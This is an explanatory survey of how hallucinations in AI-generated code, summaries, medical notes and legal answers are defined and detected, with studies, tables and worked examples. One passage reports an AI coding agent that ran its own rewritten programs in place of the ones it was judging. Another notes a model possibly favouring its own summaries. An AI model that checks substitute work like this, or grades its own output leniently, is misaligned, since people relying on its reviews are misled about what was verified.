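Models use nonexistent packages far more often when the user supplies the name. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 requests that no program could satisfy, some of which named a nonexistent package. The models accepted nonexistent npm packages in 94% of cases. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted every invented npm and Rust name in the test, but Churilov found that when nominally the same model answered ordinary prompts, only 4.8% of the package names it gave were invented. A test of false requests therefore can't predict how often developers will encounter invented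 packages in normal use.

#### When the name exists

A name that passes the registry check may still belong to the wrong package. Dasu and colleagues describe a model that recommended `pywfm` for reading waveform files from an oscilloscope. PyPI has a package called `pywfm`, but it is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015. A simple lookup would miss this mistake, which only the package's description or behaviour would reveal.

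The package may also be dangerous. Attackers can register a package under a name that models often invent and wait for developers to install it, a practice known as slopsquatting. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names, about 1%, had been registered within roughly six months. At least one of those packages carried malware, and at least 23 other names that models suggested had hosted malware in the past. Rust doesn't download a crate mentioned in the code unless the developer also lists it in a separate file. Once listed, the crate can run its own code during compilation, before the program runs.

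Registration can therefore turn an invented name into an existing one without making the model's suggestion any better. Churilov dealt with this by comparing each package's date with the time the model produced the name. An evaluator who checks old outputs against today's registry would miss the invented names that someone has since registered, including any registered by an attacker.

### Whether every bug is a hallucination

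*CodeTD* (2026), which presents a detector that checks programs before they run, uses the broadest definition, counting any program that doesn't solve the user's problem as a hallucination, whatever the cause.

One objection to the broadest definition is that it makes "hallucination rate" another name for the failure rate. The two rates differ considerably under the definition used by Liu and colleagues. Of their 3,120 programs, 63% failed the tests, but only 36% contained a hallucination. There were 899 faulty programs without hallucinations, and 71 programs that contained hallucinations but passed. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) also finds that most kinds of bug in generated code occur in code written by people. The broadest definition would therefore also count ordinary human mistakes, such as forgetting to handle an empty list, as hallucinations.

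One practical argument for the broad definition is that someone about to use a program mainly wants to know whether it works. According to *CodeTD*, about 78% of incorrect programs contain logical errors, so a detector that looked only for inventions would miss most failures. The broad definition also avoids guesses about causes. Liu and colleagues describe a program for exclusive-or, an operation that gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. The program returned 0 only when both bits were 1, so it wrongly returned 1 when both were 0. They classified this as a knowledge hallucination, but they acknowledge that the model may have recalled the rule correctly and made a mistake when turning it into code.

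Other researchers call an error in code a hallucination only when the model has invented something. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reserves the word for code that relies on fabricated, nonexistent or unsupported elements. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) treats existing libraries and the user's context as the facts that code must not contradict, and compares a syntax error to a grammatical mistake.

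For doubtful cases, Dasu and colleagues ask whether a perfect debugger could repair the program without changing the things it relies on. A sorting program with a wrong boundary passes this test because the algorithm is real and only a detail needs fixing, while an import of a nonexistent module fails because debugging can't make the module exist. The test is less clear when a model uses a real function for the wrong purpose. Dasu and colleagues call this an error if the function could meet the requirement on some reading, and a hallucination if the model claims that the function does something it doesn't. The same line of code could therefore be classified either way, depending on the comment beside it.

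The best reason to keep the categories separate is that the same remedy can affect them differently. Liu and colleagues prompted a small model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, to explain the requirements before writing each program. In a sample of 115 exercises, the number of programs with hallucinations fell from 30 to 16. But across the full set, the share of programs that passed the tests also fell, from 62% to 54%. All the newly failing programs had been free of hallucinations before the change. Reporting only the overall failure rate or only the hallucination rate would have hidden one of these effects.

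When the same model instead received relevant code from the project, hallucinations fell and the pass rate rose from 15% to 27%. These tasks came from real projects, where missing information was a common problem. The experiments used one very small model, so the effects may differ in size for current models.

Even among inventions, the remedy varies. Dasu and colleagues compared requests for nonexistent packages and software features with requests for impossible programs, such as one that contradicts a mathematical theorem. On the impossible programs, models with up to about 7 billion parameters hallucinated 84% of the time, and those with at least 80 billion did so 32% of the time. On the nonexistent packages and features, the difference was smaller, with rates of 88% and 61%. A larger model may recognise an impossible algorithm without help, but it will often still need a registry lookup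 to catch an invented package.

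## How are errors in code detected when tests replace a source document?

Evaluators usually run a program to decide whether it is right, because comparing it with a reference program can be badly misleading. In this example, the first function is the reference, and A and B are two attempts at the same task, returning the lowest price in a list.

```python
# Reference
def lowest(prices):
    return min(prices)

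# Candidate A
def lowest(prices):
    best = prices[0]
    for p in prices:
        if p < best:
            best = p
    return best

# Candidate B
def lowest(prices):
    return max(prices)
```

Candidate A returns the same price as the reference for any non-empty list. Candidate B returns the highest price instead of the lowest, but it scores 0.70 on BLEU, a word-overlap metric from machine translation, while A scores 0.18. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the shares of an output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the reference. (It also penalises outputs shorter than the reference, but that doesn't affect these scores.) If every name, number and symbol counts as a word, the shares are 8/27, 5/26, 4/25 and 3/24 for A, and 10/11, 8/10, 6/9 and 4/8 for B.

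*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python exercises, reported the same problem in real output, where wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones. HumanEval instead uses tests that each run the program on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test. Researchers often summarise the results as pass@k, the share of exercises for which at least one of k attempts passes.

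### Language models as judges of code

Someone has to write the tests, so researchers have tried asking language models whether a program is correct. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested models as judges on two tasks. In the first, eight models judged 2,686 Java and Python functions, some written by people and some by the models themselves. The models saw a description of what each function should do but no reference solution, and the researchers compared the models' verdicts with test results. In the second, five of the models rated 1,163 code summaries, which are short descriptions of functions, from 1 to 5. Nine people rated the same summaries, with three people rating each one.

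GPT-4-turbo was the best judge of both code summaries and code correctness, but it was much better at judging summaries. Its agreement with the median human rating of how well a summary covered the code was 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but also works for ratings. Agreement was lower on conciseness (0.40 and 0.36) and readability (0.29 and 0.44). Its judgments of whether code was correct had a kappa with the test results of only 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. Alpha and kappa aren't directly comparable, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

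The judge's error rates differed between the two languages. It accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. In Python, it accepted 35% of the wrong functions and rejected 54% of the correct ones. It also rejected about 47% of the Java functions written by human programmers, all of which had passed the tests.

Crupi and colleagues examined samples of the eight judges' mistakes by hand. When a judge accepted a wrong function, the most common reason (37%) was that it missed a bug. In another 32% of cases, it lacked information about other code the function needed. When a judge rejected a correct function, the most common reason (33%) was a hallucination, such as criticism of a statement that wasn't in the function.

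They also rewrote correct functions without changing their behavior, for example by renaming a variable or turning one kind of loop into another. GPT-4-turbo had accepted all the originals but rejected 21% of the Java rewrites and 36% of the Python ones. Its verdicts therefore depended partly on how the code was written, a weakness it shares with BLEU.

#### Current judges

Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes, at least on short functions. In March 2026, Jin and Chen reported in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often rejected correct code. They used pairs of correct and buggy Python functions from three collections, including HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). In November, Farrag repeated the experiment in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and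 Claude Haiku 5.5, and then checked the labels. The table shows the results when the models gave only a verdict. Farrag calculated the averages in the first row.

| Judges and labels | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 11.5% |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9% | 6.8% |
| Farrag's six models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 1.0% |
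| Farrag's six models, labels also corrected by hand | 3.7% | 1.0% |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison because they used the same programs and scoring. False rejections fell by about two thirds and missed bugs by about two fifths. Some settings differed, so the models may not account for the whole improvement. The last two rows also include Java versions of the HumanEval exercises.

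The earlier miss rate of half and the recent one of 1% don't show how much judges have improved, because the studies used different kinds of bugs and code. Most of Farrag's buggy programs were correct functions with a mistake inserted, and such bugs seem easier to find than the ones models make themselves. In the study by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the wrong Java functions, but when they planted bugs in functions it had correctly accepted, it caught at least 88% of them in each language. The functions Crupi and colleagues used also came from real software projects, and many depended on code the judge couldn't see.

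False alarms still matter when bugs are rare. If 10 of 100 programs are buggy, the corrected rates imply that a judge would flag 9.9 buggy programs and 3.3 correct ones, so a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

Jin and Chen found that judges rejected more correct programs when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix. Farrag found a smaller increase in false rejections, from 3.7% to 5.9% on the corrected labels. But the developer also gets a failure analysis. When the judges correctly rejected a buggy program, their explanations identified the planted bug 99.5% of the time, as graded by other language models, and 93.1% of their fixes passed the tests.

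Letting the judge run code didn't obviously help. Farrag gave a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra permission to run Python while it judged HumanEval programs. The agent accepted no buggy programs but rejected 18% of the correct ones. It used commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, and in 168 of those it ran its own rewritten version instead of the program it was judging.

### When the tests are wrong

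Tests can be wrong in both directions. A weak set of tests accepts faulty programs, and a test with a wrong expected result rejects correct ones. Crupi and colleagues found both problems in CoderEval, the collection of 460 programming problems that they used for judging code. They removed problems in several steps:

| Check | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Problems at the start | 230 | 230 |
| The collection's own solution failed the tests | −20 | −39 |
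| A function with no code in it passed | −9 | not reported |
| A function that only returned a fixed value, such as 0 or nothing, passed | −17 | −1 |
| Problems left | 184 | 190 |

That left 374 problems. These checks catch only the worst tests, since a set of tests that rejects an empty function may still accept one with a subtle bug.

Farrag found a more basic fault in the MBPP files that Jin and Chen released. The test code defined three checks for each function but never ran them, so every function that loaded without crashing passed, including 252 buggy ones. Once Farrag made the checks run, no buggy function passed, and 26 of the 533 supposedly correct entries failed. Tests that did run could also miss bugs. In QuixBugs, a collection of classic algorithms with known bugs, 35 of the 40 buggy programs passed the released tests.

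Stronger tests still missed some errors. Farrag kept 424 programs as correct after checking the labels, but 79 of them later failed on inputs that their instructions allowed. In 29 of these, the only fault appeared at a numeric limit, such as with integers too large for the program to store. Many of the other 50 had faults that would matter to an ordinary user.

The judges helped to find these faults. Farrag looked for errors in every supposedly correct program that a judge had rejected when asked for an explanation and a fix. He found that 39 of them were faulty, and in 29 cases a judge had already named the fault. The original scoring had counted those correct objections as false alarms. However, Farrag looked mainly at rejected programs, so some faulty programs that every judge accepted probably still count as correct. The true rate of false rejections may therefore be slightly higher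 than 3.7%.

Sometimes a coding task contradicts itself. One MBPP exercise asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and its example gives 4 as the answer for 5. But 4! is 24, which isn't divisible by 5, so no program can satisfy both the instructions and the example. Summaries have a similar problem when the source document contradicts itself, but a test suite automatically grades programs against one side of the contradiction.

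### Semantic entropy

Another way to find likely errors is semantic entropy, one of the detectors that Janiak and colleagues tested on question answering. Kuhn and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect hallucinations in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). It has three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness.
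2. A program groups the answers that mean the same thing.
3. The entropy formula turns the sizes of the groups into a score:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. H ranges from zero, when every answer is in one group, to log n, when all n answers are in different groups. Some versions weight each answer by the probability the model gave it instead of counting all answers equally.

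For ordinary text, two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. "It was published in 1813" and "1813 was the year of publication" belong together. "It was published in January 1813" belongs in a separate group, because it entails the other two but they don't entail it.

This grouping step fails on code. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested it on programs written by five models, using a standard entailment classifier built for sentences. The classifier put nearly all the programs for a problem in one group, even when they did different things. The AUROC for predicting which programs were wrong was between 0.47 and 0.58, close to chance, except in one case, where it was 0.74.

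#### Grouping programs by what they do

The solution is to group programs by their behaviour. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) does this with symbolic execution, which analyses a program with symbols in place of specific inputs. If the entropy across the groups is above a set threshold, the system abstains. Because no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) uses a simpler method. It runs all the programs on the same inputs and groups those that give identical outputs. The inputs don't need known correct answers, so this method can work without a full set of tests.

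Suppose a model writes five programs that should each return the lowest price in a list, ignoring negative prices. The table shows what each program returns for three lists.

| Program | [4, 2, 9] | [4, −1, 9] | [7] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Removes negative prices, then takes the minimum | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 2. Does the same with a loop | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3. Sorts the non-negative prices and takes the first | 2 | 4 | 7 |
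| 4. Takes the minimum of all the prices | 2 | −1 | 7 |
| 5. Sorts all the prices and takes the second | 4 | 4 | Crash |

Programs 1, 2 and 3 behave identically, while 4 and 5 each form their own group. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so with natural logarithms:

H = −(0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.2 × log 0.2 + 0.2 × log 0.2) ≈ 0.95

The highest possible value for five programs is log 5, or about 1.61, so the programs disagree moderately.

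The entropy depends on which inputs are tested. Without the second list, program 4's outputs would match those of the first three, and the entropy would fall to 0.50. Entropy also can't detect a mistake that every program shares. If all five mishandled negative prices the way program 4 does, the entropy would be zero even though all five were wrong.

Entropy describes the set of answers, so it gives programs 1 and 4 the same score. Bouchard and colleagues also tested scoring each program by the share of the other programs that behave like it. That share is 2/4 for program 1 and 0 for program 4.

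*Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) adds a measure of how far apart the groups are. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) tries to avoid generating repeated answers by training a classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether the entropy would be high. One version predicts this before the model writes anything.

#### How well it works

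Bouchard and colleagues grouped programs by asking a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether two programs would always give the same outputs. This doesn't require running the programs, so the method can be used when running code is impractical. They tested it on 1,711 problems, with 11 programs for each. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models that wrote the programs. The last row shows the best simple method, which uses the point in a program where the model's word probabilities were most spread out.

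| Method | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, grouped by entailment | 0.50–0.53, with one at 0.74 | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Entropy, grouped by behaviour | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Least certain point in one program | 0.77–0.80 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.62–0.71 |

Changing only the grouping step made semantic entropy useful for Python and SQL, a database query language. The simple method needed no changes and was nearly as good for Java, using one program per problem instead of 11.

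Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java scores were lower because Java programs contain a lot of boilerplate, which makes the samples less varied. Faulty labels may also have contributed. The Java exercises are translations from MBPP, the collection in which Farrag found many errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the tests on 91% of the Python problems, which came from programming contests, but on only 53% of the Java exercises, which are meant to be basic.

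When the researchers checked the grouping model by running programs, its groups were at least 93% pure, so it rarely grouped programs that behaved differently. It more often separated programs that behaved the same, including 10–18% of Python programs and perhaps as many as 45% of SQL queries. These splits make the entropy too high. Bouchard and colleagues still recommend running the programs if good tests and a safe place to run them are available.

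### Descriptions of code

When a model describes code in words, the code is a source document, so methods from summarisation become relevant again. Robinson and Kummerfeld (2025), in *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation*, compared automatic scores for code summaries with people's overall ratings. BLEU had a correlation of 0.28 with those ratings. Claude's ratings had a correlation of 0.47, or 0.46 when Claude saw the code but no reference summary. The reference added almost nothing because Claude could check the summary against the code.

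Claude gave the highest possible rating to 92.7% of its own summaries. This may be favouritism, but people had not rated those summaries, so they may also have been good. Crupi and colleagues did have human ratings for GPT-4-turbo's summaries and found no sign that the model favoured them.

Descriptions of changes to code are harder to check. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, studied commit messages, which say what a change does, and review comments, which should point out problems with it. They trained three models for these tasks and labelled 1,596 outputs. Depending on the model, 43–47% of review comments and 14–22% of commit messages contained hallucinations.

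One model suggested replacing the name `orderPathKey`, which appeared nowhere in the code change. This is a hallucination in the usual sense, but the researchers also counted review comments that described a change instead of reviewing it, such as "This is a temporary fix". Summaries have no exact equivalent of this second error, so hallucination rates for review comments aren't comparable with those for summaries.

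The annotators couldn't decide on 22–43% of each model's review comments, often because a comment mentioned something outside the few lines of code they could see. Even after they revised their guidelines, their agreement (kappa) in a second trial round was only 0.56 for review comments and 0.38 for commit messages, though they later settled their differences by discussion.

Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam then tested 26 ways of detecting the hallucinations. Some compared the output with a human-written reference, and others used the model's word probabilities or measured which parts of the code most influenced the output. The table gives the AUROC of the best single metric they reported and of several metrics combined.

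| Detector | Review comments | Commit messages |
|---|---|---|
| Best single metric | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Combination without a reference | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Combination of all types | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Combining metrics helped because they tended to flag different outputs, but the gain for commit messages is smaller than it looks. BLEU's reported AUROC on this task is 0.35, which is below chance because the calculation treats a high score as a sign of error, when low overlap with the reference is the warning sign. Reversing the score gives 0.65, higher than any single metric in the table. The combined results may also be too optimistic, because the researchers fitted the combination to the outputs they had labelled.

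The combined detector correctly classified about 83% of the review comments. About 81% of the comments in that test contained hallucinations, so a detector that flagged every comment would have been almost as accurate.

### Formal mathematics

A program can also run without errors and still express the wrong idea. This is a common problem in autoformalisation, which translates mathematics from ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean, so that a computer can check proofs. Lean's compiler can check that a statement is well formed, but not that it matches the original problem.

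*FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the original statement concerns the product of two functions, f · g, but the formal version contains their sum, f + g. Both versions compile. Other errors come from Lean's rules. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula that looks right on paper can mean something else in Lean. A computer could correctly verify a proof of such a statement, but it would be a proof of the wrong statement.

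The ground truth is therefore the meaning of the original text, as it is for a summary, but a formal statement normally can't leave anything out. Wang and colleagues listed 28 error types in three groups. Semantic errors change the mathematics, constraint errors change the conditions under which it applies, and implementation errors come from the way Lean calculates. If an error fits several types, a fixed order of priority determines which one applies.

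They then asked Claude Sonnet 4 to insert these errors into correct statements, kept only the results that compiled, and trained a small model, FormalRx-8B, to decide whether a statement is wrong, name the type of error, locate it and write a correction. Human experts agreed with 85% of a sample of the automatic steps used to build and score the system.

FormalRx-8B had an F1 of 0.88 at detecting wrong statements, but three quarters of the test statements were wrong, so calling every statement wrong would have scored 0.86. Qwen3-4B, a general model without this training, called nearly every statement wrong and scored 0.85. FormalRx-8B was much better at telling wrong statements from correct ones, as its sensitivity and specificity show. The table compares these with its results on two other collections, whose errors arose naturally. The figures are calculated from the published accuracy,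 precision and recall.

| Test set | Statements that are wrong | F1 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalRx's own test, inserted errors | 75% | 0.88 | 84% | 82% |
| ConsistencyCheck, natural errors | 34% | 0.60 | 65% | 73% |
| EPLA, natural errors | 31% | 0.50 | 49% | 79% |

The lower base rates explain part of the fall in F1, but the detector also missed many more errors. It missed about half of those in EPLA, although Wang and colleagues warn that some of EPLA's labels are unreliable. On ConsistencyCheck, several general models did better, including GPT-5-mini, which reached an F1 of 0.74.

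The kind of error used in training made an even bigger difference. Wang and colleagues trained another version on errors from six mechanical edits, such as changing a number or turning an equality into an inequality. That version found only 5% of the errors when tested on the 28 types.

Naming the type of an error was harder than detecting the error. FormalRx-8B had an F1 of 0.71 at naming types, and the best general model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had 0.48, but the general models hadn't trained on the list of types. Neither outside collection labels error types, so nobody has tested whether FormalRx-8B can name natural errors as well as inserted ones.

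## What has to change in medicine and law?

A failed test is enough to show that a program is wrong, but a doctor also needs to know how much harm an error could do. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives the example of a system that summarises a consultation. If the summary wrongly states that the patient was vomiting, the patient could receive the wrong treatment, whereas the same error about the patient's wife probably won't change the patient's care. A metric that counts unsupported claims treats the two errors as equal.

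### Weighting errors by harm

Reiter argues that a system with more errors can be the better one if fewer of them are damaging. The table compares three invented systems that each wrote 100 consultation notes. The harm score uses a weight, w, which is the number of minor errors that one major error is worth:

harm score = minor errors + w × major errors

| System | Major errors | Minor errors | All errors | Harm score if w = 10 |
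|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 10 | 64 |
| C | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A and B make the same number of errors, but B's harm score is more than three times as high. C makes the most errors but has the lowest harm score. A would rank ahead of C if a major error counted for less than six minor ones. Labelled data can't determine how much weight a major error gets, so people who understand the clinical consequences have to choose it.

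Severity also matters when evaluating detectors. A detector that caught A's nine minor errors but missed the major one would have 90% sensitivity, yet it would leave 10 of the 19 harm points in the notes.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors grade the severity of real errors. They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, varying the instructions they gave the model. GPT-4 wrote nearly all the notes, mostly from transcripts of mock consultations in primary care. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note sentence by sentence against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or care.

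The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%), and 84 of the 191 were major. They sorted the hallucinations into four types, which the table compares with the closest terms from summarisation.

| Type | Share | What the note does | Closest summarisation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 43% | Adds something the transcript doesn't contain | Extrinsic error |
| Negation | 29% | Denies a clinically relevant fact | Intrinsic error |
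| Contextual | 17% | Mixes topics that were unrelated in the consultation | None |
| Causality | 10% | Gives a cause that nobody stated | Discourse link error |

An example of the last type comes from *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, in which clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records. A model wrote that a doctor had raised the dose of a patient's diabetes medication because of "worsening control". The doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the lower dose, and the repeat blood test hadn't been done yet. The summary had the right drug and dose, but the next doctor might conclude from it that the disease was progressing.

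Asgari and colleagues then graded each major error for risk with a method adapted from medical device certification, which combines the error's worst likely consequence with its likelihood. One patient's death is a "major" consequence, and several deaths are "catastrophic". The likelihood bands are wide, and the middle one runs from 10% to 60%, so a developer could cut an error's frequency from 50% to 15% without changing its risk grade.

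All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose note-writing product they were improving. The harm was also hypothetical, since the doctors estimated what might happen to fictional patients.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed risks to patients. The hallucination rates in that review ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that range could be because studies used different units, such as sentences or whole notes. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 191 sentences, which was 1.47% of all sentences. If each of those sentences was in a different note, 42% of the 450 notes would contain a hallucination.

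### Checking for omissions

If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the note leaves it out, checking the sentences in the note won't reveal the omission. The evaluator also needs to go through the consultation for facts missing from the note and judge which ones matter.

The doctors in the study by Asgari and colleagues made this second check on 49,590 transcript sentences and found 1,712 omissions (3.45%), of which 286 were major.

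There were 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations per note, a ratio of nine to one. Some of that gap may come from facts that the patient and doctor discussed over several sentences, each of which could count as a separate omission. The percentages are closer, at 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for hallucinations, because omissions are divided by the number of sentences in the transcripts, including small talk, while hallucinations are divided by the number of sentences in the notes.

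Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm, because 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of omissions. That is true of a single error, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so omissions may have been the larger risk overall.

A developer who tracked only hallucinations would have missed the biggest improvement in the study. Over several rounds, the researchers rewrote the instructions for structured notes, adding rules on style and which headings to use. Across the 25 notes, hallucinations fell from four to three, while major omissions fell from 61 to zero.

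The choice between the two best sets of instructions also depended on omissions. The first set produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions, while the second produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. The first is better on hallucinations alone, but it produced eleven major errors in total, compared with two for the second.

The two kinds of error also occurred in different places. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, where a doctor writes instructions for colleagues and the patient. More than half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem, and about a third concerned medical history, medication or family and social circumstances. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which covers 100 emergency visits, also suggests that the location of errors varies with their type. A doctor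 with little time could therefore check the plan for hallucinations and the history for omissions.

### Discharge summaries

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary that covers what happened during the stay and what should happen next. The second part may contain decisions that nobody had written down before, such as "see a cardiologist in two weeks". A summarisation metric would flag that instruction as an extrinsic error.

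Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, measured how common such content is. They took 200 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a database of patient records, and collected the clinical notes from each stay. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and the medical model Med42-v2 70B, each wrote a discharge summary from these notes. A third model, GPT-OSS 120B, split the models' summaries and the doctors' originals into single facts and answered two questions about each fact:

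1. Do the notes fully support it?
2. Does the other summary of the same stay also contain it?

| Author | Facts | Supported by the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 33,522 | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 10,417 | 65.4% |
| Med42-v2 | 11,900 | 63.5% |

The share of supported claims doesn't measure the quality of these summaries. The models scored more than three times as high as the doctors, whose summaries included facts that weren't in the source text. The journalists' summaries in the 2020 study of BBC articles also included such facts, but those were mostly background. In a discharge summary, they may be the instructions that the next doctor needs most.

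Many of the 81% of doctors' facts that lacked support may have been on record elsewhere rather than clinical judgement, because the researchers supplied only written notes and left out tables of laboratory results and medication orders. In 86 of the 200 stays they also had to cut the latest notes to fit the models' input limit, but this doesn't explain the result, because the supported share was even lower, at 14.3%, in the 114 stays with complete notes. The study therefore shows that lack of support is poor evidence of error in this task, but nobody checked whether the unsupported facts were correct, so it can't show how many of the doctors' additions were right.

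Comparing a model's summary with the doctor's has the opposite weakness, because it penalises the model for missing facts it never received. Dua and colleagues therefore calculate agreement separately for supported and unsupported facts:

overlap = M / (R + G − M)

For supported facts, R is the number in the doctors' summaries, G the number in the model's summaries and M the number they share. One summary may express in two facts what the other expresses in one, so M is the average of the shared facts counted from each side. For Llama, the doctors' summaries had 6,301 supported facts, of which 2,091 appeared in the model's. The model's summaries had 6,814, of which 3,240 appeared in the doctors'. M is therefore 2,665.5, and the overlap, M / (R + G − M), is 2,665.5 / 10,449.5, or about 0.26. For unsupported facts, the average overlap was only 0.03.

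Agreement on supported facts correlated only weakly with agreement on unsupported facts, at 0.22 for Llama and 0.17 for Med42. For Llama's summaries, ROUGE-L, the word-overlap metric, had a correlation of 0.49 with agreement on unsupported facts but only 0.10 with agreement on supported ones. A developer trying to raise the ROUGE-L score would therefore reward the model for guessing what the doctor decided. SummaC, the entailment metric, correlated only weakly with agreement on either group. It can show that a summary agrees with the notes, but not that the model chose the facts a doctor would choose.

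The supported facts also show the usual trade-off between omissions and additions. Med42 left out 57% of the supported facts that doctors had included, compared with 67% for Llama, but it added more supported facts that the doctors had not considered worth including (4,829 against 3,574). These counts weight every fact equally, so we can't tell from them which model's summaries were safer.

### Certainty in radiology reports

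Radiologists choose their words to show how sure they are. "No evidence of inflammation" and "inflammation cannot be ruled out" concern the same condition, but only the second is likely to lead to further tests. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored certainty separately from factual agreement.

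Researchers edited radiology reports and checked whether the changes appeared when a model rewrote the reports for patients. In one report, they changed "mild" thickening of the gallbladder wall to "severe", and "no evidence" of inflammation to "cannot exclude". The new summary correctly described the thickening as severe and said inflammation couldn't be ruled out. Other edits removed whole findings. Because the researchers made the changes, they knew what each summary should reflect and didn't need a reference summary.

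The experiment used 300 CT and MRI reports, six models, two prompts and five levels of editing, which gave 18,000 comparisons. GPT-5 judged the summaries. It first listed the condition, location, severity and certainty of each finding, then scored whether each summary preserved the unedited facts, reflected the edits, kept the level of certainty and added anything new.

GPT-5-mini did best. When the researchers swapped words in the report, it preserved the unedited facts in 85–86% of summaries and the level of certainty in 85%. It added unsupported content in 28–30%, compared with 35–36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 41–42% for MedGemma, a medical model. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

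The certainty score partly duplicates the factual agreement score, because the researchers' definition of factual agreement already requires the right level of certainty. The instructions to the judge also describe failure only as increased certainty. They include no guidance for scoring a summary that makes a definite finding sound doubtful, which could lead a patient to ignore the finding.

The analysis by type of word is more informative. The table shows how often GPT-5-mini's summaries did not reflect the changed words, according to the judge.

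| Type of word changed | Changes missed |
|---|---|
| Anatomy | 23.7% |
| Certainty, such as "cannot exclude" | 22.3% |
| Description, such as "mild" | 21.2% |
| Disease | 8.1% |

Of the words the researchers singled out, "suspicious" had the highest miss rate, with 24 of 46 changes missed. An evaluator who checked only the names of diseases would overlook most of these failures. However, some of the misses may be errors by the judge, GPT-5, because a change counted as missed whenever GPT-5 failed to list it.

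The researchers also sorted 100 hallucinations from 66 GPT-5-mini summaries. Of these, 45 were follow-up recommendations that the report didn't contain, and only two were invented diseases. Advice to see a doctor about a finding might be sensible, so, as with discharge summaries, someone has to decide whether the model should give it.

### Correctness and authority in law

A lawyer needs a correct answer and a legal source that supports it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) judged the two separately when they tested legal research tools. These tools search a database of legal documents and pass the results to a language model, which writes an answer with citations.

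The researchers first decided whether each answer was correct, incorrect or a refusal, then checked the citations in the correct ones. A correct answer was "grounded" if its citations supported it, "misgrounded" if they didn't and "ungrounded" if it had none for its main claims. The table applies the scheme to their example question, whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

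| Answer | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Incomplete |

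In computer science, an answer is usually called grounded if it agrees with the documents the model received. Magesh and colleagues also require those documents to be the law that applies. This is stricter than faithfulness, because a legal database contains many decisions that later courts have overturned. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a rule from the California case *Arturo D.* as current law and cited the decision that had overturned it. A program that checks whether citations exist would pass this answer, and an entailment metric might too, if the decision described the old rule before rejecting it.

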